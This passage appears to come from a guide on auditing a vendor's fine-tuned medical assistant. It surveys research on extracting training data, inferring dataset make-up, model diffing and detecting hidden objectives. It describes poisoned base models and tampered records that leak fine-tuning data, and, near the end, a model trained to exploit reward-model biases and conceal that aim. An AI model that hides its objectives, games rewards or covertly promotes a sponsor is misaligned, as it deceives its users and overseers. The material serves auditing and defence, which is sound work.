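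*How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, which Llama 1 13B trained on. The model's greedy continuation of one passage matches the book except that it ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The passage therefore counts as extracted under a near-verbatim test with greedy decoding, but not under a verbatim one. The exact continuation has a probability of 0.143, so with random sampling the model would produce it about one time in seven. The probability of producing either the exact text or a close variant is at least 0.716.

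The choice of measure can change the count by a factor of four. In the accompanying paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the same researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

| | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| At least a 0.1% chance with random sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

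For 5,000 Wikipedia passages that appeared after the model's training, all of these rates stayed close to zero. The matches therefore came from training and not from Wikipedia's predictable style.

Many near-exact copies differ from the original only in trivial ways. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* counted as extracted only when the test allowed small edits, and 1,289 of those had no chance of being generated exactly. A typical difference was the spacing around a dash. The hospital could miss a copy with a similarly small difference if it searched the assistant's output only for exact copies of its dialogues.

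The exact-match probability takes a single pass through the model to compute, but the near-verbatim probability is harder because there are more than a trillion ways to change two tokens out of 50. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search. At each step, the software keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and extends each by one token. It then adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that fall within five edits of the true text. The sum is a lower bound, since the search may have dropped other close variants. The method works well for memorised text because a 50-token continuation can reach a probability of 0.001 only if its tokens have an average (geometric mean) probability of about 0.87, so its tokens are seldom far from the model's top choices.

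This calculation needs the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each step. With text-only access, the hospital would have to sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing a continuation with probability p at least once, it needs about

n = ln(20) / −ln(1 − p)

attempts, which is roughly 300 for a probability of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Measuring a probability of 0.1% accurately would take about 100,000.

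### Generating, ranking and checking

In a typical extraction, the auditor samples many outputs, ranks them with a membership test and checks the top-ranked ones. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, an early demonstration on fine-tuned models, used Llama-7B fine-tuned on 1,000 texts. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text, sampled 20 continuations, and ranked them by comparing their loss under the fine-tuned and base models. The top-ranked continuation was exactly right for about one text in seven after two passes over the data, half after three passes and nine-tenths after four.

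Those results don't show how much the ranking contributed, which Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) measured separately in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They took 1,000 passages from the training data of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and sampled 20 continuations of each opening. Choosing the continuation with the highest probability under the model was right 50.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best of ten more elaborate membership scores. On 15,000 passages, the gain was again 0.2 percentage points. The benchmark's designers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract, so an auditor should expect fewer than half of such guesses to be right.

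The small gain makes sense, because membership tests normally separate training text from other human writing. Here they have to separate it from text the model has just generated, to which the model also assigns high probability. SAFR AI had this problem with tests trained on text from inside and outside a model's original training data. The tests ranked the true continuation above 20 generated ones only about 20% of the time. Retraining them on generated text raised this to about 90%, but these tests used the model's internal gradients, which an outside auditor normally can't see.

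Membership scores were more useful for deciding which of the top guesses to believe. The best score that Al Sahili and colleagues tried compares how probable a continuation is with and without the opening that precedes it. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong guesses, it accepted 40.9% of the right ones, compared with 37.2% for plain probability. Out of 508 right guesses and 492 wrong ones, it would accept about 208 and 25 respectively, so 89% of the accepted guesses would be right. But to set that threshold, the auditor needs some guesses whose correctness is already known.

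Short, specific details can be easy to recover even after LoRA. The same researchers fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, 2,000 of which contained a phone number. They then gave each model the email up to that point:

| Times the email appeared in the training data | Numbers recovered, Llama-3.2-1B | Numbers recovered, Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
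| 1 | 33.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 | 68.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The Enron emails are public, so the base models may already have trained on some of them. Even so, the results contrast sharply with Wang and Li's experiment, in which LoRA models given an empty text never came close to reproducing a training dialogue. The models here were given most of the email.

An auditor looking for unknown records has no such openings to supply. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) measured what text-only access can recover without them. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,040 mathematics problems, then asked each for problems on about 400 topics, collecting an average of 100 outputs per topic. The models reproduced between 1.8% and 2.4% of the training problems almost word for word. The best result was about 120 problems from some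 40,000 outputs. Before fine-tuning, the same models had produced between 0.04% and 0.5% of the problems. More varied prompts might recover more of the data, and Huang and colleagues' sampling method for Distribution Provenance Audit creates such prompts from the model's earlier outputs.

### Using the chat template to draw out training data

A chat template is the fixed pattern of formatting markers around each chat message, such as one that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. These markers usually appear only in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and develop particular skills. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model would therefore associate the template with its post-training data. If a prompt ends just after the marker that opens the user's turn, the model will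 write the user's message itself, and that message should resemble one from post-training.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published all of its training data, including 939,000 examples of instructions and answers for fine-tuning. The prompt contained only the marker that begins a text, the marker that opens the user's turn and a line break. They sampled up to a million outputs and searched the fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each.

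To compare texts, they used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Two identical vectors score 1. After reading pairs of texts at various scores, the researchers set 0.95 as the threshold for a match. They also tried ordinary string matching, which measures

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

and commonly treats a similarity above 0.9 as a match.

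One output was a multiple-choice question asking for 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training data contains the same question with the same correct answer, 5184, but different wrong answers. The two versions have a string similarity of only 0.699 but an embedding score of 0.986. Both solutions also miswrite 12³ × 6⁴ as "(12)3 x 64", which would be an unlikely coincidence if the model had made up the question.

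String matching counted a negligible share of 100,000 outputs as memorised. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this undercounts the data they could extract by a factor of at least ten. That factor depends on a threshold they chose by eye and on treating a question with altered details as the same question. Treating the two as the same is reasonable if the concern is that a competitor could copy a valuable dataset. It is less suitable for the hospital, because a dialogue with a different drug and a patient of a different age is weak evidence that one particular dialogue was in the data.

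The template steered the model towards its post-training data. Across 1,000 outputs, the closest match scored 0.892 on average, compared with 0.857 when the prompt contained only the marker that begins a text. The model reproduced some examples much more readily than others, especially those that had many variants in the fine-tuning data or resembled text from earlier stages of training. Extracted examples are therefore not a representative sample of the dataset.

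The researchers also checked whether the output could replace the original dataset. They collected about 930,000 generated examples, used another model to filter them, and fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on the result. The table compares it with the same base model fine-tuned on the original data:

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
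| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The extracted data was about as useful as the original on most of the eight benchmarks, but clearly worse for following precise instructions. This is serious for a vendor whose main asset is its data. But it doesn't prove that the examples were copies, because developers often train good models on new text written by another model.

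The method also recovered exact questions from the reinforcement-learning data of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with rewards for its answers. This was unexpected because such training doesn't directly teach a model to predict the questions.

The technique has two important limits for an outside audit. It requires control of the raw prompt, which an ordinary chat service doesn't allow, and Barbero and colleagues could confirm their matches only because the training data was public.

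### Telling recovered text from invention

If the hospital could use the same prompt on the vendor's assistant, it would get thousands of realistic dialogues but have no training set to compare them with. A dialogue about a 54-year-old with chest pain might be a training record, a blend of several records or an invention. The hospital couldn't tell which from the text alone or from a high probability, because the model also assigns high probabilities to dialogues it invents.

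Similar content is particularly weak evidence. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model produced semantic matches for 2.7% of the training problems after fine-tuning, but it had already matched 1.3% before. Nearly half as many matches would therefore have appeared without training on this data.

The hospital can deal with part of this problem by searching the model's output for its own dialogues. It could generate 100,000 dialogues and look for close matches to 5,000 that leaked and 5,000 similar ones that didn't. Suppose it finds 40 matches in the leaked group and six in the other. Roughly six matches would be expected by chance, and the leaked group's 34 extra matches point to the leak. The two groups need to be as similar as dataset inference would require, and several matches to the same standard advice should count only once.

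For text from anywhere else, the hospital needs outside confirmation, for example from a clinic named in a letter. Without it, the hospital should describe the output as possible training data.

### Base models and data prepared for extraction

A company that supplies a base model can prepare it so that more of a vendor's fine-tuning data can be extracted later. Someone who contributes part of that data can also make more of it extractable. Both need only the finished model's text output, not access to its weights.

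Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples and tried to recover the users' messages word for word. They recovered 9.1% with an ordinary base model and 39.6% with a prepared one. The highest figure across several models and datasets was 76.3%, rising to 94.9% in an ideal case where the attacker knew which words the messages began with. The prepared models did as well as ordinary ones on standard tests of ability, so a vendor would have had no obvious reason to suspect them.

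Contributors of data have less influence, but they can still increase extraction substantially. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, 50 tampered records, about 1% of the dataset, raised the near-verbatim extraction rate for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2.38% to 8.84%. The best filter they tried caught 39% of the tampered records, and most of the records it flagged were harmless.

The hospital may therefore underestimate how much text a supplier could extract from the vendor's version if it tests for leaks by fine-tuning a clean copy of the base model. A high extraction rate from the vendor's assistant also does not prove that the training was careless. The hospital should ask where the vendor obtained the base model, whether the file matches the official release, and who contributed to the fine-tuning data. A match would not protect the hospital if the company that published the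 model had prepared it to leak fine-tuning data.

### Estimating the make-up of the data

The hospital may care less about individual records than about the dataset as a whole. A model trained mostly on young men's dialogues, for instance, might give poor advice to older women. Since extracted records are not a representative sample, counting the women in them could give a misleading answer. Property inference instead tries to estimate the proportions in the training data from samples of the model's ordinary output.

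Even the general subject of fine-tuning data can be hard to identify from a model's outputs. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that a classifier identified the domain correctly from generated text alone in 23 of 36 runs (63.9%, with a confidence interval of 42% to 86%). Adding token probabilities didn't improve the result.

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called PropInfer to study whether an attacker can infer proportions in fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned three base models on sets of 6,500 patient-doctor dialogues in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, then tried to recover that percentage from the models' output.

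Their simpler method, the generation-based estimate, needs only text:

1. Give the model a neutral opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and sample many continuations.
2. Have another model label the patient in each one as female, male or unclear.
3. Divide the number of female patients by the number labelled female or male, and average the result over several openings.

Huang and colleagues used three openings with 2,000 samples each, although in their best case 500 samples were enough to bring the error below two percentage points.

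The second method uses shadow models, which the auditor trains to imitate the vendor's model. The researchers fine-tuned at least 35 of them on datasets with between 20% and 80% female patients. They measured how often certain words appeared in each shadow model's output, then trained a small statistical model to predict the percentage of female patients from those frequencies. As that percentage rose, "her" and "female" became more common and "his" and "he" became less common. Applying the statistical model to the word frequencies in the vendor model's output gives an estimate of the percentage of female patients in its fine-tuning data.

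The accuracy of both methods depends on whether fine-tuning covered the whole dialogue or only the doctor's replies. The table gives the average error in percentage points across the three true shares:

| Base model | Whole dialogue, generation-based | Whole dialogue, word frequencies | Replies only, generation-based | Replies only, word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
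| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

An auditor who ignored the model and always answered 50% would have an average error of 13.3 points. The generation-based estimate is much more accurate than that after training on whole dialogues, but no better after training on replies alone. This is because the patient's sex usually appears in the patient's message, and if the vendor trained the model only on replies, the patient messages it generates mostly reflect the base model.

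Vendors often train only on the answers, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues note that some widely used fine-tuning software includes the users' messages by default. The hospital therefore has to ask the vendor whether it trained on those messages before it can interpret the result.

Word frequencies help when the vendor trained only on replies, but to use them the auditor must know the base model, the fine-tuning procedure and the size of the dataset, and must have similar data for the shadow models. When the researchers used Llama-3 shadow models to study a Llama-1 model trained on replies, the error was about 20 points at both 30% and 70% female, no better than always answering 50%.

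Medical conditions were easier to estimate because doctors mention them in their replies. When Llama-3 was trained on replies alone, the generation-based estimates had an error of 1.4 points for mental disorders (5.1% of the dialogues) and 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%). The error was larger for childbirth, at 7.7 points on a true share of 10.6%. Only 0.3% of the untuned Llama-3's dialogues mentioned childbirth, and Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had discouraged the subject.

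### Interpreting an estimate of 62%

Suppose the hospital samples dialogues from the assistant until it has 1,000 in which the patient is clearly male or female, and 620 of the patients are female. The standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) = 0.0153

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.62 ± 1.96 × 0.0153, or 59% to 65%. With 4,000 dialogues, it would narrow to between 60.5% and 63.5%.

This interval describes only the assistant's output. The difference between that output and the training data can be much larger than the interval. Before fine-tuning on medical dialogues, the PropInfer base models already produced 62.6% female patients (Llama-3), 64.2% (Llama-1) and 67.7% (Pythia). A result of 62% could therefore come entirely from the base model.

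The Llama-3 results for training on replies show that the output may respond very little to the data. The average error in the estimated share of female patients was 23.6 points when the true share was 30% and 14.0 points when it was 70%. If those errors were towards the base model's 62.6%, the estimates were about 54% and 56%, a rise of about two points when the true share rose by 40. More samples would have measured the output more precisely without revealing any more about the data.

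Leaving out the unclear cases can add another bias. Women's dialogues may reveal the patient's sex more often than men's, for example by mentioning pregnancy. If 60% of women's dialogues and 40% of men's reveal it, a dataset with equal numbers of each will appear to be 60% female. The PropInfer errors don't include this effect, because the researchers removed unclear dialogues before training.

The hospital can measure much of the bias by fine-tuning copies of the base model on dialogues with 30%, 50% and 70% female patients, following the vendor's procedure as closely as possible, and sampling each copy with the same prompts. Suppose the copies produce 45%, 55% and 65% female patients. A result of 62% from the assistant would then correspond to a true share of about 64%. Because the share in the output changes only half as much as the share in the training data, the interval would double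 in width and run from 58% to 70%. This interval still wouldn't account for any difference between the vendor's training and the hospital's imitation of it. If all three copies produced about 55%, the hospital couldn't use this method to estimate the true share.

### A defence that changes the ratio

A vendor can also hide the proportions without changing the original fine-tuning data. In a defence described by Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, the vendor trains the fine-tuned model further to favour output about whichever group appears too rarely, until the output reaches a chosen ratio, such as 50% female.

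They tried two versions on Llama-1 models that had trained on whole dialogues. One, DPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The other, GRPO, gives a reward to each output that moves the ratio in the right direction. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points:

| Defence | Generation-based estimate | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 |
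| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 |

Guessing 50% every time would give an error of about 13 points, so the defence made the generation-based estimate no better than that. Word frequencies still gave some information. The defence hardly changed the quality of the models' medical answers, so using it would have little downside for a vendor.

The protection was weaker against new prompts. With four openings that the vendor hadn't used in the extra training, the error of the generation-based estimate was 11.7 points after DPO and 7.6 after GRPO, compared with 4.2 without a defence. An auditor should use several differently worded openings. If they give clearly different ratios, or if word frequencies and generated patients lead to different estimates, the vendor may have adjusted the output. Poor shadow models could also cause these disagreements, so they are a reason to question the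 vendor but don't prove concealment.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the defence to hide demographic bias in training data. If the vendor's dialogues came mostly from men, the assistant could still generate equal numbers of male and female patients without having learned any more about women's symptoms. The hospital would learn more about how well the assistant serves women by testing its advice on women's cases.

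## Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model to see what changed

The hospital could know who appears in the fine-tuning data and still not know what the vendor trained the assistant to do. One way to find out is to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, which is called model diffing.

### Why a comparison helps

Most of the assistant's habits come from the base model, and an auditor who studies the assistant alone can't tell which ones the vendor added. Anthropic compares the task to reviewing a software update, where a programmer uses a "diff" tool to find the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading a million. A comparison can also reveal changes that no existing test covers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that such a comparison could have caught the excessive flattery in a 2025 update to GPT-4o before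 release.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* directly tests whether access to the original model helps an auditor. The researchers made small changes to a model's answers, such as altering the indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. One automated auditor could question both the original and altered models, while another could question only the altered one. The auditor with both models almost always scored higher. In the indentation test, it noticed the new indentation but not the connection with animals. The other auditor reported that the model named all the dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby, which may have been true but wasn't the change the researchers had made. They had chosen subtle changes because auditors with one model often noticed the obvious ones.

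### When the base model is closed or unknown

If the base model is closed but still sold, the hospital can send prompts to both models and compare their responses. Google DeepMind did this with several pairs of Gemini models. If the vendor won't name the base model, the hospital can use a likely candidate, but some of the differences it finds will then not come from the vendor's training.

An earlier version of the base model may be close enough if the fine-tuning left a strong trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared ten fine-tuned models with versions from before chat training. An automated investigator identified the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as it did with the exact starting models. However, it relied on the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing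 text), which an outside auditor normally can't see. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* replaces the base model with a reference model that has a safety prompt, but this method needs token scores.

The hospital can also compare the assistant with its control model, the copy of the base model fine-tuned on public medical dialogues. This would filter out many of the changes that any medical fine-tuning causes, such as sounding more like a doctor.

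### Comparing the two models' answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a procedure that needs only text:

1. Send the same prompts to both models and collect one answer from each.
2. For each prompt, have another language model list the differences between the two answers, such as "Model A is more concise".
3. Replace the models' names with a neutral placeholder, convert each difference into a vector that represents its meaning, and group similar differences into clusters. Because of the placeholder, "Model A is more concise" and "Model B is more concise" end up in the same cluster.
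4. Have a language model summarise each cluster as a hypothesis that the auditor can test. Attribute the behaviour to the model that most of the differences in the cluster name, and discard the cluster if fewer than 65% of them name the same model.
5. Test each hypothesis on new prompts. A language model acting as judge sees the two answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. It picks the answer that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither.

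Two numbers summarise the result:

frequency = (prompts where the judge picks an answer) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis) / (prompts where the judge picks an answer)

Suppose the hospital tests the hypothesis that the assistant recommends the sponsor's drug more than the base model does. The judge picks an answer for 40 of 500 new questions, and 36 of those answers are the assistant's. The frequency is then 8% and the accuracy is 90%. Picking at random would give an accuracy of about 50%.

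Earlier work combined a behaviour's frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues point out that this can hide an important difference. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The first could be dangerous despite being rare, while the second barely distinguishes the models.

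### Results from real user prompts

Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to generate hypotheses and another 500 to test them. They first examined a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give harmful advice on other subjects. These were three of the hypotheses about the fine-tuned model:

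| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| It gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Its answers are much shorter | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| It often makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |

A frequency of 3.4% is 17 prompts out of 500, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all 17. Picking at random would produce that result about once in 131,000 attempts. An auditor who looked only at the most frequent differences would have learned that the answers were shorter and missed the dangerous advice.

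The second model was a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. The procedure detected that its answers were shorter, more repetitive and sometimes false, but it did not detect the assumption. The assumption does appear when a user asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. When Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts, both the base model and the fine-tuned one assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. A larger search produced 513 especially suitable prompts, but the result was the same.

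The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female user. Google DeepMind's agents, which write their own prompts, also missed the assumption, though they reported other differences that seemed real, such as plainer formatting.

A text-only comparison can't find a difference that never appears in the answers it collects. If one prompt in 2,000 triggers a behaviour, 1,000 random prompts have a 61% chance of including no trigger. The hospital should therefore add questions about the condition that the sponsor's drug treats, and vary the patient's age, sex and medical history.

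In their third test, Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The differences were subtler than in the fine-tuned models, and the hypotheses averaged only 63.4% accuracy, compared with more than 87% in the earlier tests. The hospital could run the same comparison whenever the vendor updates the assistant.

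### Avoiding chance findings

When a comparison produces many hypotheses, some will pass a statistical test by chance. If the hospital tested 135 hypotheses about two identical models and accepted any with a p-value below 0.05, it would expect about seven false findings.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, correct for testing many hypotheses at once. They group related prompts and generate one hypothesis for each group, typically from 20 pairs of answers. Another language model then reads answers to new prompts, without being told which model wrote them, and uses the hypothesis to score how well each answer fits one model or the other. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sets a stricter threshold for this test, so that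 on average no more than 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

The first test compared a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personalities with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis identified the personality, even though the prompts concerned other traits. However, a personality that affects every answer is easier to detect than a preference for one drug.

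The number of findings in Pope and colleagues' other tests depended heavily on the prompts. For a model given extra training to make it forget Harry Potter, the comparison confirmed none of 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values, but an average of ten out of 50 from prompts that asked the model to complete factual text. On the factual prompts, the altered model more often left blanks or gave wrong answers. Pope and colleagues would have seen no side effects if they had used only the prompts about personality and values.

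In another test, they changed ten facts in a Llama model by editing its weights directly. One of the edits involved Albania's capital, and the edited model tended to bring up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had found almost no change. The procedure cost about $0.09 per hypothesis, or roughly $12 for 135 hypotheses, so the hospital could afford to repeat it with several sets of prompts.

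### Diff Mining

Fine-tuning can also change the scores behind an answer without changing the words. Before it computes probabilities, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores for every token v at each position in a text:

Δ(v) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

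Diff Mining compares the two models' scores for every possible next token, whereas membership tests that use the base model compare only the scores of the token that actually comes next. The text can be ordinary web pages unrelated to the fine-tuning. Training on one subject can raise the scores of related words at almost every position. In a model trained on documents with false facts about baking, the score of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of 30,000 positions.

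At each position, the auditor lists the K tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token makes the list. In this invented example, K is 2 and the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Text so far | "patient" | "statin" | "green" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| My favourite recipe uses | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| The council voted to | +1.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
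| She painted the | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| **Times in the top two** | **4** | **3** | **1** | **0** |

Any medical fine-tuning would produce the high count for "patient". The count for "statin", a type of cholesterol drug, would deserve a closer look if the sponsor sold one. Kocher and colleagues recommend using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, with K set to 100. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because converting logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token at a given position, which leaves the order of the differences unchanged.

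A single list can mix several subjects together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the largest increases in a table M, with one row for each position and one column for each token, and fill the remaining cells with zeros. They then look for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product is as close as possible to M:

M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together. W gives each topic's strength at each position. Suppose "cake" and "oven" both rise by 2 at one position and by 1 at another, while "code" and "script" both rise by 3 at a third. A baking topic with strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions and a programming topic with strengths of 0, 0 and 3 would reproduce the table exactly.

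One test of this method used a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments. One of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the headings of the training documents.

### Finding implanted biases

Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 implanted biases. Other researchers had trained it to hold false beliefs about reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate", "atomic" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

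The choice of text affected which biases appeared. On multilingual text, Diff Mining found words for colours, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. On school mathematics problems, it found "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. The hospital should therefore run Diff Mining on medical text as well as web pages, and in every language its patients use.

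These results are leads rather than complete explanations. Kocher and colleagues could match the words to a list of biases they already had. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model had learned about chocolate, and do the same for many less useful words.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses the two models' scores to generate text, so that the output can reveal a whole implanted fact instead of one word. At each step, it gives every possible next token the score

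(1 + β) × ln p(fine-tuned) − β × ln p(base)

where β sets how strongly to amplify the difference. With β = 1, this is the logarithm of p(fine-tuned)² / p(base). Suppose the text so far is "For high cholesterol, I recommend". Both models might give "exercise" a probability of 0.5, while the probability of "statins" is 0.001 in the base model and 0.02 in the fine-tuned one. The adjusted values are 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5 for "exercise" and 0.02²/0.001 = 0.4 for "statins". The fine-tuned model would normally choose "exercise" 25 times as often, but after the adjustment the two are almost equally likely.

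### Why test models may be easier to read than real ones

Researchers usually test these methods on models they have trained to have one unusual behaviour or set of beliefs. Minder and colleagues argue that such models can be unrealistically easy to interpret. They compared the activations of 33 such models with those of their base models on the first few tokens of random web text. The average difference often indicated the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it.

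They think this happens because every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme. If all the training documents are about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely at all times. To check this, they removed the shared shift in activations from three models. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

They then gave an automated investigator, based on GPT-5, the job of working out what each model had learned. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 generally meant that the investigator had identified the broad subject or type of behaviour:

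| What the investigator could use | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with 50 prompts sent to both models | 39% | 1% |
| Activation results, with five prompts sent to both models | 91% | 30% |

When it had only text, the investigator did best on models that played a word-guessing game, because they openly described the game to users. But it almost never recovered the details of what a model had learned, even though these models were supposedly easy to read. The hospital should expect similar difficulty if it relies on a few dozen prompts.

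Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. Minder and colleagues started with 40,000 documents containing false facts, and adding just 4,000 ordinary ones clearly weakened the traces. When half of the mixture was ordinary text, no investigator had an average score above 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well, which explains part of the weakening. Training a model for general conversation left little or no trace, while more realistic training on a specialist subject left a partial one.

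Diff Mining worked better than the activation method on the mixed data. Kocher and colleagues tested it on 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on the baking documents mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, it found more relevant words, and an investigator given those words scored higher. In many cases, the mixing also left a misleading trace by raising the scores of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues think the ordinary text may have contained such language or partly undone earlier training to suppress it.

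*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) found hidden behaviours easier to uncover in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. A vendor could use demonstrations to promote a drug by including the drug in a few hundred of the 10,000 dialogues. The hospital can estimate its chances of noticing this by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on such a mixture and running the same comparison.

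### Which interfaces provide the scores

Diff Mining works best with scores for every token in the vocabulary, typically 100,000 to 200,000 at each position. The hospital can compute these scores itself for an open-weight base model, but it would usually need the vendor's help to get them for the assistant. Kocher and colleagues note that some commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens, and the limits vary by provider. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide log-probabilities.

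A short list of likely tokens omits much of the information. After "The train leaves at", a word such as "statin" would not appear in either model's top 20, even if fine-tuning had made it several times more likely. Kempf and colleagues tried a related method using the top 20 log-probabilities from the two Gemini releases. They looked for the positions where the models disagreed most and sampled short continuations from each, but found mainly differences in formatting and minor wording. Kocher and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling could fill in some of the missing scores.

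If the vendor won't release the assistant's full scores, it could run Diff Mining on texts the hospital chooses and return only the word counts. This would keep the weights private, but the hospital would have to trust the counts or ask an independent laboratory to produce them.

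## Searching for an objective the model conceals

A comparison with the base model can show that the assistant recommends the sponsor's drug more often than it used to. It may not show why, and a vendor can train a model to hide the reason. An audit of the hospital's suspicion could recover three different things:

- a behaviour, such as recommending the sponsor's drug more often than an equally suitable rival
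- the source of that behaviour, which might be a sentence in the system prompt or a few hundred dialogues that mention the drug
- the aim, meaning the rule that explains the behaviour and predicts what the assistant will do in new cases

The hospital can measure the behaviour by counting answers. It can establish the source only by seeing or changing the system prompt, or by seeing the training data. It can only infer the aim, by testing cases where competing explanations predict different answers. For example, an assistant trained to promote the sponsor should also favour the sponsor's inhaler, even if no training dialogue mentioned that inhaler, while one that learned to prefer newer drugs should favour whichever inhaler is newest.

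### A model trained to hide its objective

Marks and colleagues set up a blind test of this kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to write whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, even if users would dislike the result, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training, which they repeated on Llama 3.3 70B:

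1. The model trains on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate.
2. Further training encourages answers that exploit the biases. Marks and colleagues used example answers followed by reinforcement learning, and the replication used pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
3. The researchers try to make the model reveal its objective, then train it to give answers that conceal it.

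Both groups left five biases out of the second stage. The replicated model learned to exploit those five as well, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. An auditor needs this kind of evidence to show that a model has an objective.

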